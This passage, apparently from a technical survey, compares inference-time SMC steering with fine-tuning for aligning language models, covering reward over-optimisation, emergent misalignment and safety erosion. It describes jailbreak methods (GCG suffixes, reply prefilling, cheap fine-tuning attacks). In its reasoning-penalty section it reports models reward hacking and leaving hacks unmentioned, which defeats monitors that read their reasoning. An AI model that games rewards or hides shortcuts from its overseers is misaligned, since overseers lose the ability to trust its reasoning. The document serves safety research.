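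The researchers tested resistance to attack with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. For each of ten requests, GCG optimised a ten-token suffix over 250 steps. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored any of 1,000 answers to the altered request below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test covered only ten requests, and the same reward model had guided the training.

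RePULSe needs enough training time. With a weaker KL penalty, models take longer to converge, and after two passes through the data RePULSe was far behind competing methods that had made four. A well-trained starting model could also be harder to improve, because its bad answers may be too rare for q to learn from. Because q is trained to produce harmful text, a capable version would be dangerous if it leaked.

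The finished model answers users without q or a reward model, so a developer runs the sampling only during training. Like any fine-tuned model, it can still produce a bad answer.

### Why image results carry over only in part

SMC can also steer image diffusion models, for which the usual alternative is fine-tuning on a reward. The weights and resampling work as they do for text, but images are an easier case. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over a set number of steps. At each step, the network can estimate the finished image, and an ordinary reward model can score that estimate. The early estimates are blurry but cover the whole image. A partial text answer provides no comparable estimate of how it will end, so a text sampler needs rollouts or a trained twist.

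Copying particles also does less damage in image diffusion than in token-by-token text generation. When the later steps add fresh noise, copies of one image can still diverge in every pixel, although their overall layout may already be similar. Copies of a partial answer keep the same existing tokens unless the sampler goes back and rewrites them. Success on images is therefore weak evidence that the same number of particles would be enough for a long answer. Diffusion language models, such as the one Wang and colleagues steered, are closer to the image case.

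### Hostile prompts, long conversations and agents

Safety training has known weaknesses, which might be a reason to use an external scorer. *Saffron-1* cites one attack that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for $0.20. Another got past the safeguards of Claude 3 and 3.5 every time by starting the model's reply with words of agreement.

The second attack would also make sampling harder. Every particle would begin with the attacker's words, so most of the base model's likely continuations would comply with the harmful request. A cost model could still penalise these continuations, but harmless ones might be so rare that a small set of particles contained none, and the program would then have to withhold the answer. An attacker who knew about the cost model could also look for requests whose harmful answers it scores as safe.

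None of the steering experiments on harm and preferences described here tested such an attacker. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) to future work. GCG did adapt its suffixes to the models trained with RePULSe, but these were fine-tuned and answered without a sampler.

The steered models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) compares its method with a 70-billion-parameter DPO model, but that method revises answers in response to written feedback and does not sample from a target distribution. These studies do not test whether the results would hold for the leading models of 2026.

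The evaluations of LARA and InferenceGuard did not measure harm over long conversations. Both methods score one answer at a time, so a user could spread a dangerous request over many turns, each of which stays within the limit. An agent could likewise cause damage through steps that each look harmless. A cost model for agents would have to score the whole sequence of actions, and the sampler would need that score before the agent did anything irreversible.

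## When the score is wrong

A reward model that scores ordinary answers accurately can still score a few unusual ones far too high. In Zhu and Lu's analysis, an inaccurate twist increases the computation needed but doesn't change the target distribution. An error in the final potential does change the target, so better sampling reproduces the error more faithfully.

Suppose that 0.1% of a base model's answers are bad, and that a faulty reward model gives them a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. With β = 0.1, the potential is e¹⁰ = 22,026 for a bad answer and 1 for the rest. The share of bad answers in the target is

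0.001 × 22,026 / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999 × 1) = 22.03 / 23.03 ≈ 96%

A perfect sampler would return a bad answer 96% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the unsteered model. The bounds on log Z would still confirm that the sampler had reached its target.

With few draws, the sampler is safer only because it rarely finds a bad answer. Importance sampling from the base model approaches the 96% as the number of draws grows, while best-of-N goes all the way to 100%:

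| Draws | Best-of-N returns a bad answer | Importance sampling returns a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% |

Ordinary testing can easily miss such a fault, because a test on 1,000 answers from the base model has a 37% chance of containing no bad answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible answers, in which the reward correlates positively with true acceptability under the base model but is highest for a "hack" that makes up 2% of outputs.

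The result is very sensitive to β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the bad share of the target from 96% to 13%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds more generally that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

### How best-of-N rises and falls

Most reward models are useful but faulty. Suppose 5% of the base model's answers are good and correctly receive a reward of 0.5, 94.9% are ordinary and receive 0, and 0.1% are bad but wrongly receive 1. Best-of-N returns a good answer only if it draws at least one good answer and no bad ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.949^N.

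| N | Good | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 0.21 |
| 77 | 91% | 7% | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.82 |

This is over-optimisation. The reward keeps rising, but the proportion of good answers peaks at N = 77 and then falls.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a general bound with the same two opposing effects. One ingredient is coverage, which measures how readily the base model produces the answers of an ideal policy π*:

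C = E_π*[ π*(x) / p₀(x) ]

If π* returns only the good answers in the example, C is 1/0.05 = 20. The other ingredient is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the base model. With rewards between 0 and 1, and N large enough relative to C, best-of-N falls short of π* by at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows because the pool becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because the pool becomes more likely to contain an answer that the reward model scores too highly. In the example, ε² is 0.001, but the second term is 0.1 at N = 10 and reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at N = 1,000.

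Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed shortfall generally shrinks only as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that the best possible algorithm can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε, which is much smaller when the reward model is accurate. Best-of-N comes close to this rate only under a stricter coverage condition, which limits the ratio π*(x)/p₀(x) for every answer, not just on average.

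*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Under its theorem, quality can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers both best-of-N and the exact target as β decreases.

The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose that an answer is good if its score lies between the 40th and 80th percentiles or above the 98th, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 42% of the time with N = 1, 52% with N = 2, 29% with N = 10 and 87% with N = 100, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if quality rises to a single peak and then falls as the score increases. Without that condition, a developer can't assume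 that the first peak in quality as N increases is the highest.

### Measurements with real reward models

The rise and fall also occurs with reward models that nobody designed to fail. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three small instruction-tuned models to sample 512 answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model to choose among them. As N increased, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern on GSM8K with a reward model from the same OpenAssistant project.

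How much selection is safe depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then applied best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest true reward reached as N increased. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

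Their theory explains this with a limit on the gain in true reward, which is at most proportional to

√( min(K, log M) )

where K is the KL divergence from the base model. Moving further than about log M adds risk without adding benefit. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, so 500 times as much data only doubles the useful divergence and raises the attainable gain by about 40%. The data support slow growth more clearly than this exact formula, since log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model (R² of 0.990 against 0.992).

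### What changes in a particle filter

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as under the base model. A particle filter can exceed this limit because each resampling step can multiply the share of a favoured opening by up to N.

If a bad answer requires two unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 32, the base model writes it about once in a thousand times. When the scorer strongly favours both steps, an SMC filter with 32 particles has a 64% chance of finding the first one. If it does, it fills the set with copies that contain that step and has a 64% chance of finding the second. It therefore returns the bad answer about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for best-of-32. SMC finds rare good answers in the same way, by building on partial answers that score well.

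A learned twist removes the remaining protection. With a perfect twist for the faulty target in the first example, even a single particle would return a bad answer 96% of the time.

The experiments on particle filters mostly concern errors in the scores of partial answers. Giannone and colleagues flattened the resampling probabilities to counter overconfident early scores. They also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. With up to 4,000 tokens per answer, the plain particle filter solved 20.0% of the problems and best-of-N solved 13.3%. With up to 12,000 tokens, the plain filter solved 26.6%, best-of-N 28.8%, and the flattened version 38.9%. The plain filter tended to settle on shorter solutions. They note that flattening can reduce the harm from overconfident scores but not from scores that are consistently inaccurate.

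None of these studies measured how true quality changed as the number of particles increased under a faulty final score. The argument that SMC over-optimises therefore relies on theory, calculations like these, and measurements of best-of-N.

### Tempering and pessimism

Tempering means raising β so that the target responds less strongly to the reward. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This is importance sampling with the base model as the proposal. They trained very small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which they treated as the true reward, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where best-of-N peaked and then declined, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β reached the peak without the decline. Where the reward model was wrong from the start, ignoring it worked best.

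The catch is that tempering weakens the pull towards good answers too. Pessimistic sampling, Huang and colleagues' remedy, changes the shape of the target instead:

σ_pess(x) = p₀(x) · max( 0, (r(x) − c) / β )

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's weight now grows linearly with its reward and no longer exponentially. This distribution is the optimum of an objective like the one for RLHF, but with a chi-squared divergence in place of the KL divergence. The example with good, ordinary and bad answers shows the difference:

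| Target | β | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.1 | 24% | 72% |
| Exponential | 0.15 | 45% | 25% |
| Exponential | 0.2 | 36% | 9% |
| Exponential | 0.5 | 12% | 1% |
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 29% | 1% |
| Pessimistic | 0.026 | 96% | 4% |
| Pessimistic | 0.001 | 49% | 51% |

No value of β brings the exponential target above 45% good answers. A bad answer has twice the reward of a good one, so its potential is the square of the good answer's. As β falls, bad answers therefore dominate before good ones become common. Huang and colleagues make the general point that the KL-regularised target, which SMC steering normally uses, can miss the optimal guarantee for every β. The pessimistic target can reach the guarantee, but if β is too small, the error in the reward still dominates.

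On GSM8K, their pessimistic sampler did not lose accuracy as N grew, whereas best-of-N did. They used rejection sampling, but max(0, r − c) is a valid potential, so SMC could aim at the same target after estimating c from ordinary samples. But pessimism also suppresses rare answers that deserve their high scores. If the 0.1% in the example were truly excellent, the exponential target with β = 0.1 would return them 72% of the time, compared with only 4% for the best pessimistic setting.

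### Several judges and hard checks

Adding a second reward model helps if its errors fall on different answers. In the example with β = 0.1, suppose the second model gives the bad answers a reward of 0 and otherwise agrees with the first. Averaging the two rewards cuts the share of bad answers from 72% to 2%, and using the lower of the two cuts it to 0.01%. If both models make the same mistake, the share stays at 72%.

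*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a theoretical justification for combining reward models. *Whether or Where?* (2026) is more cautious about the experimental evidence, saying that ensembles can reduce some forms of over-optimisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns that the judges on a panel may all favour long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose the blind spots they share.

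A hard check can remove a fault altogether, because a potential of zero overrides any reward, but it has to catch nearly every bad answer. If it catches nine in ten, their share falls only from 72% to 21%, because each one it misses still has a potential of 22,026. The checks that improved code and SQL in Loula and colleagues' experiments were combined with the base model's own probabilities, not with a learned reward that the sampler was over-optimising, so those results are only indirect evidence for this remedy. Wahi gives the example of restricting access so that an agent cannot read the stored correct answers and score highly by copying them.

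### Choosing how hard to optimise

Without a better scorer, a developer can still limit the damage by using a small sample of trustworthy judgements to choose N or β. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, takes answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score, and finds the setting at which further optimisation stops helping. The true scores can come from a stronger model that would take too much compute to run on every answer. *Whether or Where?* proposes an audit that checks whether the answers a reward model ranks highest in a fixed pool are the most useful. It also proposes a rule for setting N and validates the rule on held-out data.

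Schweisthal and colleagues need only one answer with a known true score per prompt, plus extra answers from the base model that need no true score. Their estimate works because best-of-N depends only on rank. If a fraction F of the base model's answers score below a given answer, best-of-N makes that answer about N · F^(N−1) times as likely. With N = 8, an answer at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 3.8 in the estimate, and a median answer gets 0.06. A second model that predicts true scores makes the estimate more precise, and errors in those predictions do not bias it.

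Their safer rule selects an N above 1 only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the improvement is above zero. Otherwise it returns a single ordinary answer. With enough data, the developer can set the probability, such as 95%, that the chosen N is no worse than the base model. In their tests, this rule chose a harmful N less often than the rule that picks the N with the highest estimated quality, and both rules did much better than always using 256 answers.

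The condition "with enough data" is hard to meet when faults are rare. In the first example, 1,000 logged answers have a 37% chance of including no bad ones, in which case analyzing them could not reveal what happens at N = 1,000. Schweisthal and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses precision at large N. Their guarantee is for best-of-N and would need a new derivation for SMC, where an answer's chance of being returned depends on its whole history of scores.

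### Fine-tuning against the same scorer

Reinforcement learning has many more chances to find a rare fault in the score than a ten-particle sampler, which starts afresh with every prompt. If the score overrates 0.1% of answers, a training run that generates a million would produce about a thousand of them even if their probability never changed. In practice their probability rises, because each update makes the overrated answers more common in later batches.

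*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual course of over-optimisation in training, in which the score keeps improving while quality levels off and then declines. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often.

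A fault that training has amplified is at least easier to notice before release. Testers would quickly spot a model that gives bad answers 96% of the time, but they could easily miss a sampler that does so 1% of the time. The sampler's rate would also rise if somebody later used more particles. Once testers have found the fault, developers can correct the sampler's potential and change its very next answer, but they have to retrain the fine-tuned model.

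Comparing steering and fine-tuning at an equal KL divergence from the base model controls for how strongly each optimises the score. If both reach the exact target σ, they produce the same distribution and so exploit the scorer equally. No distribution at that divergence has a higher average reward than σ, because it would then also score higher on the penalised objective, which σ maximises. That reward includes whatever the scorer gets wrong.

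At equal divergence, best-of-N and the exponential target σ give different results, and either can be worse. In the example with good, ordinary and bad answers, best-of-77 has a divergence of 2.9 and returns 91% good and 7% bad answers. The exponential target at the same divergence returns 43% good and 38% bad. Best-of-N does worse in one of Wahi's examples, where the base model gives a worthless answer half the time and the scorer rates it 0.90, just above the best answer at 0.85. At a divergence of 0.49, average true quality falls from 0.31 for the base model to 0.08 under the exponential target and 0.05 under best-of-four. The exponential target depends on the size of a scoring error, so large overestimates of rare answers do the most damage. Best-of-N depends only on how answers rank, so it does worse when a common bad answer narrowly outscores a good one.

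Wahi also shows that a larger divergence does not always mean more exploitation. In a case with three answers, the scorer overestimates the base model's quality by 0.33. The overestimate is 0.40 for a distribution at a divergence of 0.013, but only 0.15 for another at 0.28. A small divergence does limit how much the average overestimate can grow. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width 1, the increase is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 at a divergence of 0.02.

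These comparisons use exact distributions, but a real training run only approximates σ. Aouad and colleagues found that the exponential target followed the same growth law as best-of-N, but they computed the target by reweighting samples, not by training a model with reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't settle which approach exploits errors more in practice. The divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for 16 answers, whereas only the KL penalty and the developer's decision to stop limit the divergence of a training run.

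## Which kinds of drift fixed weights prevent

A faulty scorer does damage on the prompts where a developer uses it. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on prompts that nobody trained on or scored, because one set of weights produces every answer. Suppose a training step of size η makes answer y to prompt x more likely. It also changes the log-probability of answer y′ to an unrelated prompt x′, by approximately

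η · ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y′ | x′)

This is the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. It is zero only if the gradients are at right angles, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

SMC steering does not update the base model's weights, so steering some prompts has no effect on later ones. Each prompt has its own target distribution, which is the base model's distribution if the potential is 1 for every answer to that prompt. However, all prompts share the weights of a learned reward model or twist, so retraining it for one kind of request can change its scores on others.

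Keeping the weights fixed is not enough to protect unrelated capabilities. Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it adds a vector to the network's internal activations. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) cites findings that fixed steering vectors work unreliably across inputs and degrade unrelated capabilities. A potential avoids this degradation only if the developer confines it to the prompts it was written for.

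### Forgotten skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier measurements of this loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The losses range from about 2% after supervised fine-tuning combined with DPO to about 10% after fine-tuning on several tasks in turn. One of the listed studies found that fine-tuning mostly skews the model's inference about which task it has been given, and does not erase the skill.

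Reinforcement learning does less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models on the same prompts with each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on new and old tasks. The difference was largest in mathematics, where models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost a lot of their earlier ability while improving only slightly on the new task. The KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point predicted how much the model forgot.

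The reason is still disputed. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models and traced it to training on the model's own current outputs, not to the KL penalty. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions and found that output KL did not fully predict forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning taught the task faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits behind earlier skills.

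Developers can also reduce forgetting without giving up supervised training. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that adding a KL penalty greatly reduced the loss of general knowledge while the model still learned the new task.

SMC steering completely prevents forgetting because it doesn't change the base model's weights. A potential can still block a skill while it is in force. For example, a model under the five-letter rule can't write the word "photosynthesis" until the program drops the rule.

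### Lost diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the openly released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think models are trained on long reasoning traces, the Instruct models are trained on broader data, and the RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

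| Series | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

(The changes are in percentage points of the pretrained model's diversity.)

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on programming problems from MBPP, but 83% remained on the instruction-following test IFEval. In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models beat the pretrained model in more than 97% of comparisons, but their stories became much more alike.

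The two training stages that sampling can most easily replace are DPO and reinforcement learning. In the Think series, these stages together left diversity unchanged, so replacing them would not have preserved any. In the Instruct series, they reduced diversity by 28 points. To keep the diversity lost in supervised fine-tuning, a developer would have to steer the pretrained model, which is worse at following instructions.

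Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time alone cannot repair the loss. They tested this by suppressing the Think models' written reasoning, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks and recovered almost no diversity. They did not test a potential that favours rare answers. Such a potential could raise the share of an answer that the base model still writes occasionally, but a sampler with a few dozen particles would seldom find an answer with a probability of one in a million.

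Fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output so much. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that gives the model a token for each of several modes and rewards differences between the modes, provided the answers are good. The paper argues that preserving variety during training is a more fundamental solution than intervening at generation time.

SMC also loses diversity when it resamples. *Keep the Lineages Alive* counts how many of 16 initial particles still have descendants at the end of a run on school mathematics problems. With standard multinomial resampling, the average was 5.2 for one diffusion language model and 1.1 for another. Even when all 16 weights are equal, one round of multinomial resampling eliminates about a third of the particles by chance. The paper's remedy combines chopthin with a floor that keeps every weight at or above 1/16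 of the largest, and it raised the first model's average from 5.2 to 10.0. The floor shifts the target distribution slightly because it raises the lowest weights above their correct values.

These losses matter most to a user who wants several different answers from one run. If the user takes only one answer per run, each run starts with new particles, so the answers can still differ. But with a very small β, even separate runs will return similar answers.

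### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave far outside that task, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on code with security holes and found broad misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned something about the intent behind the code.

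Testing a fine-tuned model without comparing it to its base model can make inherited faults look new. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures the change from the base model on eight kinds of misbehaviour and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control. It describes the misalignment caused by harmful datasets as robust across model families and sizes, even when training adjusts only a minimal add-on to the network. The type of misbehaviour depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations.

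*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. The size of the effect in ordinary practice is therefore uncertain, but SMC steering can't cause it, because it doesn't train the base model on the narrow task.

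But the potential for such behaviour exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the original model's activations that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data all use. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards.

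A badly chosen potential can select this behaviour within a single answer. Suppose the base model writes as a careful programmer 99% of the time and as a malicious one 1% of the time, and that the first writes insecure code in 5% of answers and the second in 80%. If the potential accepts only insecure code, the malicious share of the target is

0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

Anything else in that answer, such as advice to the user, is then 14 times as likely to come from the malicious persona. The malicious persona's share is still 1% on an unrelated prompt, but fine-tuning on the same insecure code might change that.

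### Later training that erodes safety

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model for their own purposes. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing this with harmless data. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then counted harmful answers to requests from a safety benchmark. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

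| Training on Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answers | Llama: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful answers | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

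Fine-tuning all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples brought its general knowledge score close to 25%, the level expected from guessing. A drop that large suggests harsh training settings, to which some earlier work attributes much of the loss of safety. LoRA did far less damage, but with enough data it also weakened Llama's safeguards.

Choosing the data carefully did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but after fine-tuning on them, more than half of the model's answers were still harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity filters don't help either, because harmless examples contain nothing toxic to detect.

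Fixed weights have their clearest practical advantage when a company needs only a certain format, vocabulary or style, because it can write a potential and leave the safety-trained model as it is. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly recommends trying prompts and other changes at generation time first, and fine-tuning only where those fail.

A potential can also remove safeguards, even when it is unrelated to safety. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 94% of the time, always in plain prose, and complies the other 6% of the time with a numbered list of steps. A hard constraint requiring a numbered list gives every refusal a potential of zero. The target then contains only harmful answers, and a masked proposal will produce one on the first attempt. The program should therefore accept a refusal as a valid answer in any format.

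### Changes over a long conversation

A chatbot's weights stay the same during a conversation, whether or not developers fine-tuned it beforehand. Any change in its behavior over many turns comes from the growing text it takes as input, so fixed weights give SMC no advantage over fine-tuning in preventing this kind of drift.

Steering each reply separately can even add a distortion. In the A/B example, suppose A and B are two possible first replies, and the second reply satisfies the rule with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. A sampler that handles one turn at a time doesn't account for this difference, so it starts 80% of conversations with A. Under a target for the whole conversation, 31% would start with A. This is the same error as in masking, but with whole replies instead of tokens, and correcting it would require a prediction of what the user will say next, which the sampler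 usually doesn't have.

Each steered reply also becomes part of the next prompt. If the potential selects text that the base model rarely writes, later turns start from an unusual conversation, and the model may keep writing similar text even after the program removes the potential. One advantage of leaving the potential in place is that its score still applies at full strength at turn 100. The steering experiments did not cover this, and *Constitutional adapters* tests jailbreaks spread over several turns, which are attacks rather than gradual change in an ordinary conversation.

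### When the base model is replaced

Developers often replace models, and some parts of an SMC sampler do not transfer to the new model. A parser or the five-letter rule works with any model. A reward model may be less accurate on the new model's answers if they differ from the answers it was trained on. The twist is the part least likely to transfer, because it predicts how one specific base model will finish an answer.

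Suppose the old model usually ended well after opening B, but the new one ends well after opening A. The old twists would then act like the swapped twists from earlier, and most small runs would miss the better opening without any sign of trouble. A twist network that outputs one value per token can't be used with a model that has a different vocabulary.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly twists become outdated. The training method in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* is a related case because its main model keeps changing. In a limited test, a target based on the original model worked less well than one based on the current weights. Results from activation steering are mixed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) cites one study in which the directions that control refusal transferred poorly between a base model and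 its post-trained version, and another in which they were stable enough to use across several fine-tuned versions.

A developer can check an old twist against completions by the new model, but must repeat alignment fine-tuning in full for a new base model, so steering usually leaves less to redo. However, a stale twist is easier to overlook than missing safety training, because the sampler still runs and returns answers.

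### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google accidentally penalized this reasoning for shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

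During training, words associated with reward hacking (shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks increased about fourfold (1.26 × 36.4/11.2), while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

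A potential that scores reasoning could select for the same silence within a single answer. Suppose that half of a base model's attempts at a programming problem take a shortcut and that, as at the start of Google's run, 11.2% of those shortcuts go unmentioned. Suppose also that shortcuts always pass the tests, while honest attempts pass one time in four. The target then depends on what the potential checks:

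| What the potential requires | No shortcut | Shortcut mentioned | Shortcut not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Reasoning that mentions no shortcut | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| An answer that passes the tests | 20% | 71% | 9% |
| Both | 69% | 0% | 31% |

Adding the check on reasoning to the test requirement cuts shortcuts from 80% of answers to 31%. But the reasoning mentions none of the remaining shortcuts, so a monitor that reads it would miss them all, and the unmentioned share has more than tripled.

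Unlike training, the sampler does not teach the model to hide. It can only select silent answers that the base model already writes, and the next prompt starts from the same probabilities. How bad the problem becomes therefore depends on the base model. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) studied a 20-billion-parameter model trained to control the form of its reasoning. Although nobody had told it to hide anything, it seems to have completed side tasks without mentioning them in its reasoning more often than the original model did. A sampler using such a model would have more silent answers to choose from.

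The steering experiments described here did not test for this effect, although the process reward models used in mathematics score written reasoning by design. It would be safer to use the potential to score only answers and actions, and to leave the reasoning to a monitor whose output doesn't affect which particle is chosen. A twist can still use the reasoning, because twists cancel in the target. With few particles, though, a twist that gives low scores to any mention of shortcuts could eliminate the candid answers early.

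### The price of leaving the weights alone

Steering does not change the base model, so the model can still do everything the potential was meant to prevent. Anyone who has the weights can run it without the sampler, either deliberately or by accident, as when a colleague connects the same model to another product and forgets the sampler.

Fine-tuned safeguards are slightly harder to remove than sequential Monte Carlo steering. A user can remove the steering by deleting a few lines of code, but needs a short training job to break fine-tuned safeguards. Guo and colleagues did this with 100 harmless examples on a single data-centre graphics card. When developers publish a model's weights, neither approach will stop a determined user for long.

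The sampler has an advantage over fine-tuning when customers can reach the model only through a company's servers. The $0.20 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked through a fine-tuning service, so a potential running on the company's servers would still have scored the fine-tuned model's answers. The attack would have left the twist out of date and might have made valid answers rare, but a hard check would still have blocked the outputs it recognised as invalid.

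The main argument for training is that it may instil dispositions that hold even when the model's output isn't scored. Steering affects only the text that the program passes to a potential for scoring. If an agent's tool calls bypass the potential, steering does nothing to prevent them from causing harm, while a model trained to avoid harm might still avoid it.

Training can spread behaviour beyond its examples. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training with either 256 examples or about 10,000. Both versions stopped giving harmful answers on the benchmark, even though the larger dataset came from a different source. Bad dispositions can spread too. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%. Those tasks were synthetic and similar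 in structure, so the generalisation was fairly narrow. In emergent misalignment, harmful intent spreads more widely from narrow data, and good intent might do the same.

The trained dispositions were also fragile. After training on 100 harmless examples, the version with 256 safety examples gave harmful answers 85.7% of the time, and the version with 10,000 did so 59.6% of the time. Google's penalty changed the model's written reasoning without reducing the signs of hacking in its solutions, so training can mainly affect the behaviour that is scored.

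Guo and colleagues found that the damage was also shallow. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying at the start of the answer. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. Starting each answer with words such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, reduced harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. That prefix is a crude hard constraint on the opening of the answer, because replies to harmless requests would also begin with an apology.

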